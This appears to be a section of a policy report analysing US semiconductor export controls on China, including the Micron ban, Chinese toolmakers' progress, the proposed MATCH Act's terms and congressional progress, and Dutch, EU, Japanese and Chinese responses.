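### Memory chips: Micron's lost customers

China itself created a similar gap on 21 May 2023, when its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, the only large American memory maker. Micron estimated that it could lose a tenth or more of its worldwide revenue.

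According to press reports in April 2023, the White House asked the South Korean government to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to make up the shortfall if Beijing banned Micron. Officials attached no public penalty to the request, but they already had leverage because both companies ran large memory fabs in China under American exemptions that were due to expire that October. After the ban, a South Korean vice-minister said the companies would decide for themselves whether to fill the gap.

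In the first half of 2024, Samsung's Chinese sales were nearly double those of a year earlier, and SK Hynix's more than doubled. This is weak evidence that the two companies ignored the request, because memory prices had collapsed in early 2023 and recovered strongly afterwards, so their sales would have risen even if they had gained no customers from Micron. Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT and YMTC, were also growing and had good reason to replace Micron.

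Micron did not get the business back. In October 2025 the press reported that it would stop selling server chips to data centres in China. Other suppliers must have replaced it, but the public figures do not show how the gain was divided between Korean and Chinese companies. The request also differed from a secondary penalty because it asked the Koreans to give up sales of ordinary chips that broke no American rule, to protect an American company from Chinese punishment. The South Korean government could reasonably see that as a commercial favour.

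### Where Chinese toolmakers can already step in

If allied companies all refused to sell, China's own toolmakers would be the next candidates to fill the gap. They had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, according to the House committee. NAURA and AMEC, two of the largest, each roughly tripled their revenue between 2021 and 2024. NAURA's 2024 sales of about $4 billion were close to KLA's sales in China that year.

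| Tool | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese toolmakers | What allied compliance would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Prototypes only | Nearly everything, as no American company sells one |
| Coating and developing the light-sensitive layer | Tokyo Electron, SCREEN | Kingsemi, mostly for older chips | A great deal, as Tokyo Electron dominates |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | Small | A lot, since American companies lead but allies could fill in |
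| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | NAURA and Piotech, growing fast | Some delay, longest for the most precise films |
| Etching | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC and NAURA, strong | A shorter delay |
| Cleaning | SCREEN, Tokyo Electron, Lam | ACM Research and NAURA, strong | Little |

The table supports a narrower demand than a ban on everything. Washington would lose as much goodwill in Tokyo by seeking a ban on cleaning machines, which China can largely supply itself, as by seeking one on coating machines, for which China relies on foreign suppliers.

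Allied compliance depends most on lithography, where Chinese progress is also the hardest to judge. The Chinese government's 2015 plan called for a domestic immersion machine by 2025. In September 2024 the industry ministry promoted a machine that could print features of 65 nanometres, compared with 38 for ASML's NXT:1980i. The House committee cites reports that SMIC is testing a DUV prototype from Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier. Optics are a particular obstacle. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, and has said it would effectively have to shut down without them.

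Fouquet told reporters in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Investors are less sure, and Huxiu reports that toolmakers' shares fell sharply in July 2026 on rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry association, expects China's lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

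ASML also argues that a ban would speed up its rivals, as Dassen said of the MATCH Act in October, on the same day as Fouquet's remark. The two statements are consistent, since Chinese toolmakers may lack motivation because Chinese fabs can still buy from ASML. The House committee rejects ASML's argument, noting that China has put about $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund and that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use.

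That answers the argument about money, but ASML's stronger argument is about customers. A toolmaker improves its machines by running them in a working fab and fixing what goes wrong, and no fab manager wants to lose output on a prototype while an ASML machine is available. A complete ban would immediately give Chinese toolmakers those customers, but it would also leave the fabs without new machines until Chinese ones were ready. If Washington and its allies imposed a ban in 2027 and Xiang's dates are right, China would go without new immersion machines for one to three years, less whatever time its stockpile covers. If Fouquet's view of his competitors is right, the gap would be much longer.

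## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allied governments and their response

ASML and Tokyo Electron can still lawfully sell and service much of what American toolmakers may not, because Washington has exempted their countries from its broadest tool rules while it negotiates with their governments. A bipartisan bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would end that exemption on a fixed date. Allied governments would have a few months to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to machines from any ally that had not done so. Congress has not passed the bill, so the evidence so far is limited to how governments and companies have reacted to the prospect of it.

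### The terms of the bill

Sponsors introduced the bill in the House at the start of April 2026. Later that month Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, offered a milder substitute in committee. The table compares the original bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with the substitute, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

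| | As introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after enactment | 240 days after enactment |
| Waiver | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 60 days |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Restricted buyers | Advanced fabs; SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners; Chinese toolmakers | Advanced fabs; those SMIC, CXMT and YMTC sites that US rules already restrict; Chinese toolmakers |
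| Tools barred from all of China | Every DUV immersion machine, plus three kinds of etching and deposition tool, plus anything that already needs a licence | Tools that the US or an ally already refuses to license, plus listed categories that take in immersion machines |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

Some tools could not go to any Chinese-owned fab, including one that makes only car chips. Some buyers could get almost no foreign tools or parts, however simple. These include Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA, which need foreign components to build replacements for ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines. Both texts exempt existing fabs in China that belong to companies based elsewhere, so Samsung could keep equipping its memory plant in Xi'an.

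Baumgartner dropped a clause in the original text that covered any company with a joint research agreement with Huawei or another listed firm. He also dropped the countrywide ban on all cryogenic etching tools, though some may still fall into his text's listed categories. Officials could add any tool that no Chinese company makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This test would probably exclude cleaning machines outside the listed categories, since China can largely supply its own.

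Allies would have to require licences for servicing as well as sales. Both texts define servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates and staff training. This is the largest change for the Dutch and Japanese companies, whose governments have not restricted most servicing.

The longer deadline is close to the time willing governments have needed. The three governments reached their understanding on chip tools in January 2023, and the Dutch licence requirement took effect on 1 September, more than seven months later. The original 150 days would therefore have been too short even for a government that had already agreed. If Trump signed the substitute on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the waiver.

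A long deadline also gives Chinese fabs time to stockpile, as Huawei did in the summer of 2020. ASML sold about 90 immersion machines to China in 2024. At that rate it would ship about 59 in 240 days or 74 in 300. Officials who granted the waiver would have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling, but they would have no power to stop most Dutch shipments until the new rules took effect.

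### How American law would reach a Dutch machine

By the deadline, officials from the Commerce and State Departments would have to certify that every allied country making the listed equipment had adopted the controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not. Components count as equipment, and the substitute mentions optics and lasers among the parts officials should examine. Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's lenses and Trumpf makes lasers, could therefore need controls of its own.

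If the Netherlands were on the list, Commerce would have to issue rules covering Dutch machines. Because the de minimis threshold would fall to zero, Commerce could claim jurisdiction directly over a machine with any controlled American content. It could also do so if the machine contained any chip presumably made with American technology, as practically every modern tool does.

Commerce could also work through American parts that it already controls, for example by forbidding the use of a California-made light source in any machine bound for SMIC, wherever ASML assembled it. This approach is easier to defend because Washington would be restricting an American product, not a Dutch one, but it depends on ASML continuing to buy the part.

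Commerce would then write to the head of each company that makes the listed tools or components, setting out the new obligations and the penalties. A company that received such a letter could no longer claim in its defence that it did not know the rule applied to it. Similarly, Indian banks' payments for Russian trade fell only after an American official wrote to them directly.

Under American export law, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. Suppose ASML sold SMIC a €70 million machine at a 25 percent margin, for a profit of €17.5 million. The fine could be €140 million, so on fines alone the sale would be worthwhile only if ASML thought the chance of punishment was below one in eight. ASML also has factories in Connecticut and California that an American court could reach. The more serious danger, as ChinaTalk notes, is that Washington could cut off a company's access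 to American technology if it kept servicing machines in China.

Commerce could lift its controls on an ally's exports once that ally had adopted its own, much as the Dutch ended an American claim over two older ASML models in 2024 by requiring export licences for them. Unlike the 2024 arrangement, the substitute would require officials to restore the American controls within 60 days if they found that the ally had materially weakened its own, including by approving too many applications. That clause addresses the gap the Dutch left when they adopted a licence requirement without promising to refuse applications.

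### How much discretion the president would keep

Congress gave Trump a broad waiver for the tariffs in the Russian energy act, and he used it on the day he imposed them. The MATCH Act allows only one short extension, and only if an ally is already taking verifiable steps. Its sponsors are trying to raise p in the compliance inequality by making the penalty automatic.

An unwilling administration could still weaken the act or delay its effect. It could certify allies whose controls had "the same practical effect" as the American ones, a phrase open to interpretation. It could approve licences despite the presumption against them, or issue the rules and never enforce them. Under one clause of the substitute, nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match. The clause is presumably meant to protect American toolmakers from further unilateral restrictions, but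 officials could cite it as a reason to wait.

These escape routes matter because the White House opposes the bill, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. A foreign company would have to judge whether a president who did not want the power would use it against an ally, possibly while negotiating with Xi Jinping.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the MATCH Act with substantial support from both parties. In July senators attached the bill to the annual defence policy act, which attracts unrelated measures because it nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the manager's amendment, a package agreed by senior senators, would contain the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had led the effort.

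Reports on the amendment mention the MATCH Act but don't give its deadline, so it is unclear whether senators used the 150-day or the 240-day text. They had changed at least one of the accompanying bills, shortening a proposed ban on chip sales from two years to 18 months, so their MATCH Act may differ from both House versions. Under the Senate's original bill, which was milder in tone, officials would "encourage" allies to adopt the controls.

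The House passed its defence bill 216 to 212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). A month earlier, Baumgartner had drafted an amendment that used the substitute's wording, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, but the final House bill apparently did not include it. In late August, three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, were still asking House leaders to accept the chip measures in the Senate's version.

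By early October the armed services committees were reconciling the two chambers' bills, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On 8 December, IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said the MATCH Act was too broad and might be left out of the defence bill. He still expected enough support for restricting exports of chip technology to China.

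If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill would lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Republicans no longer control both chambers. The bill has enough Democratic support to survive that change, but its terms would be open to negotiation again.

### From silence to a campaign in The Hague

When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Dutch foreign ministry told reporters it was not its place to comment on another country's draft legislation, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. ASML also declined to comment. By June the government was lobbying against the bill in Washington. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in letters to the lower house of parliament that every country should be responsible for its own export controls, ChinaTalk reports.

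That same month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that the Dutch hoped membership would persuade Congress that they were reliable partners and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. Joining was a concession of sorts, though it did not change what ASML could sell.

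On 18 November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf to spend 9 and 10 December in Washington. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," he said. Members of parliament have also objected to the bill, including Nicole Maes, who called it disastrous for ASML and so for the Dutch economy.

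The Dutch also sought allies in Brussels. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported them at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarises reporting by Politico. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Sjoerdsma told the Dutch news agency ANP that he felt supported, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026).

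The EU was also weighing retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act* (2026). The obvious instrument is the anti-coercion law that took effect in December 2023, which lets the EU restrict imports, investment or public contracts from a country that uses trade measures to pressure a member state into changing its policy. Using it requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and its five declared supporters represent about 45 percent, and they would need at least nine more governments, some of which rely on American troops to deter Russia.

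Liu and Yang's study of trade power would lead us to expect this response. American pressure produced a great deal of diplomatic engagement in eight months, aimed at stopping the bill.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have conducted no comparable public campaign, although Japan's companies have at least as much to lose. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies the bill could affect. Tokyo Electron earned 42 percent of its revenue in China in its 2025 fiscal year, a far larger share than ASML's. Giving up every Chinese sale to comply would be profitable only if its managers put the chance of losing all their other business if it refused above 0.72, even without Chinese retaliation. If the bill affected half of those sales, that threshold would fall to 0.27.

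Japan also faces pressure from China. In 2024, press reports said that Beijing had threatened severe retaliation if Japan tightened its rules on chip tools, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces and to anyone whose work strengthened them. This pressure gives Japan reason to discuss the bill with Washington privately, so its public silence is poor evidence of either consent or opposition.

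South Korea's biggest chipmakers have less reason to object, because the bill would exempt their existing fabs in China. Restrictions on CXMT and YMTC would also hold back their closest Chinese competitors in memory chips. Smaller Korean companies that sell tools to Chinese fabs would bear more of the cost.

### ASML, its suppliers and American toolmakers

ASML has made its case mainly through its finance chief, who argued in October that a ban would speed up Chinese rivals. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from IO+, reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk, which would be most of what the company expects to earn in China this year. Zeiss has warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply worldwide.

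JP Morgan expects a smaller loss. In early December, Darroch reports, it cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected sales of less advanced machines to China to dry up if the restrictions took effect. A 10 percent cut to this year's expected sales of €44.5 billion would be about €4.5 billion, leaving €40 billion. Including the €2 billion assumed earlier for retaliation, ASML would do better to comply if it thought the chance of a full cut-off exceeded 0.16, about half the threshold for leaving China altogether. Investors seem to expect the company to comply, since a forecast that assumed defiance would have included the Chinese sales.

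The MATCH Act would both help and hurt American toolmakers. They already sell little to restricted Chinese buyers, and their Dutch and Japanese competitors would have to stop selling to those buyers too. But Commerce would also have to bar American versions of the listed tools from the rest of China, and the three American companies earned more than $20 billion in China in 2024. The technology industry has lobbied against the act and both of its companion bills, though companies line up differently on each bill.

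### Has any ally tightened its controls?

By 8 December 2026 no allied government had announced that it would adopt the controls in the bill. The Dutch licensing of older machines in 2024 and Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC in 2025 came before the bill, so neither was a response to it. Sjoerdsma said in November that talks with the United States were making good progress, but he announced no new restriction.

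This is weak evidence that the threat would fail. A government with a chance of stopping a bill has little reason to concede before the vote, and conceding early might reduce what it could get in return later. Drezner's argument that the most successful threats never have to be carried out applies once a threat is settled, and this one is not. The better test would come in the 240 days after enactment, when the Dutch would have to choose between their own licence law and an American one.

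If allied governments refused, ASML might comply anyway, as Total did in 2018 despite French objections and TSMC did in 2020 without any Taiwanese law. Shipments could then stop without governments aligning their controls, but only for as long as the American threat lasted. Under the bill, that threat expires after five years, and an immersion machine lasts much longer.

### The argument over talks and lost sales

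Supporters argue that negotiation has been given enough time. ChinaTalk reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the grace period for the Netherlands and Japan is over. After almost four years of talks, allied engineers still service machines in Chinese fabs that American engineers have left.

Opponents can answer that the talks produced the 2023 and 2024 controls, and that Washington has since weakened its case by losing experienced negotiators, licensing the H200 and suspending its affiliates rule. Both accounts fit the record. Talks have worked for new machines, where the Dutch could see a security case, but have mostly failed for servicing. Nothing since 2023 suggests that more talks would change that.

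The other main argument is fairness to American companies. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, objects that US toolmakers face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese ones. It also objects that Beijing evades restrictions on named companies by buying through fronts. Banning a tool throughout China removes the advantage of using a front, since no Chinese-owned fab could buy it.

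The sales figures support only part of this, since Tokyo Electron can have taken only a modest amount of business from American competitors and ASML almost none. The case for including ASML must therefore rest on what its machines enable Chinese fabs to make, but a countrywide ban also stops machines that would have made ordinary chips.

Supporters of a common deadline could also put more emphasis on the assurance it gives each ally. A Dutch government that aligned would know that Nikon faced the same date and the same penalty. West Germany had no such assurance when it stopped its pipe sales to the Soviet Union. This reduces the fear of losing business to another ally, though the business is still lost.

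### Sovereignty and trust

The Dutch object that a foreign legislature would decide what a Dutch company may sell from Dutch soil. Supporters can reply that the EU has itself barred European companies from dealing with Chinese banks and refineries that helped Russia, and that the bill lets an ally keep its own law if that law has the same effect. The first point has some merit, but the EU was restricting its own companies, whereas Commerce would be restricting foreign ones. On the second point, the Dutch could choose the form of their law but not its content.

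Šefčovič added that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". If he means diversion, the evidence on lithography machines mostly supports him. But the bill's sponsors are concerned with backfilling, which does not break Dutch law, so better enforcement in Europe would not satisfy Congress.

Opponents also expect the bill to make later cooperation harder. The Dutch took the risk of seizing Nexperia in 2025 partly because of an American rule that Washington then suspended. They joined Pax Silica to show they were reliable, just as Congress was preparing to penalise them. Drezner's work on alliances suggests that a government has more reason to refuse a demand if it expects another one next year.

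European opinion of the United States had already shifted before the bill. In a November 2025 survey for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, only about one in six EU citizens regarded the United States as an ally. Trump's tariffs and his position on Ukraine probably explain most of that. Still, a Dutch minister who gave in to Congress would have to defend the decision to voters with those views, which makes resisting easier.

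Supporters can point out that the European governments that defied Reagan over the pipeline in 1982 stayed in CoCom and kept restricting sales to the Soviet bloc. But they did so because they shared a military threat, and European governments see China as a less direct one.

### China's counter-threats

Beijing can raise the cost of complying, the r in the inequality, and it already punishes companies for following foreign rules. In February 2025 it put the American clothing group PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, on its list of unreliable entities after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang, which American law keeps out of the US market. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, a Canadian research firm known for taking apart Huawei's chips. In 2026 China also issued regulations against what it considers improper extraterritorial measures, in addition to the blocking rules it used in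 May. These rules could bind toolmakers' Chinese subsidiaries.

Rare earths are China's more dangerous weapon. It refines most of the world's supply, and toolmakers need rare-earth magnets for the motors that position silicon wafers. On 9 October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. For a €70 million machine, the threshold would be €70,000 of rare earths. Beijing planned to review licence applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or the tools to make them. The rule closely copied the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, and would have applied to machines that ASML sells to Intel or TSMC.

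China suspended the rule that November, but a toolmaker must consider that China could reinstate it. If Beijing answered ASML's compliance by withholding enough material to stop a quarter of the company's €35.6 billion of sales outside China, the further harm would be €8.9 billion instead of €2 billion. Complying would then make financial sense only if the chance of an American cut-off were at least 0.33, up from 0.16.

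Such a measure would also hurt Chinese buyers of phones, cars and servers, which need chips made abroad on ASML's machines. Beijing has usually preferred measures that it can lift in return for a concession. In 2025 it turned to the rare-earth rule days after Washington announced the affiliates rule, and dropped it when Washington backed down. The House texts of the MATCH Act include no general waiver that would let a president stop enforcing the act in a similar exchange.

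China's fabs are already preparing for a cut-off. Press reports in December 2025 said officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic companies. That weakens ASML's argument that a ban would start China's drive to replace the company's equipment, though a ban could still speed it up.

### Removing American parts

Foreign companies have removed American parts to escape American law before. In 1999 Washington began treating commercial satellites as munitions, so any satellite with a controlled American component needed State Department approval. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space designed a model to avoid such components and sold it to customers who wanted to launch on Chinese rockets. Some of the parts turned out to be controlled. Their American maker, Aeroflex, agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million for exporting them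 without the right licences, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. By then Congress had loosened the satellite rules, partly because American suppliers had lost business.

There is little public evidence that chip toolmakers are doing the same, and the law gives them mixed incentives. With a 25 percent threshold, a company whose machine has 27 percent American content can escape the controls by replacing a few components, but with a zero threshold it gets no legal benefit until it has replaced all of that content, including every chip made on an American machine. McGuire considers that unrealistic.

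Replacing some parts can still make a company less vulnerable. The penalty ASML fears most is losing components it cannot ship without, and each one it can buy elsewhere reduces L, the business it would lose. For DUV machines, one of the most important parts, the light source, is already available from both ASML's San Diego subsidiary and Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. Light sources for extreme ultraviolet machines have no second supplier.

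A toolmaker would probably need years to qualify replacement parts for a whole machine, because a small change in one part can spoil the alignment that chipmakers pay for. The bill would last five years, which is long enough for a determined company to begin that work.
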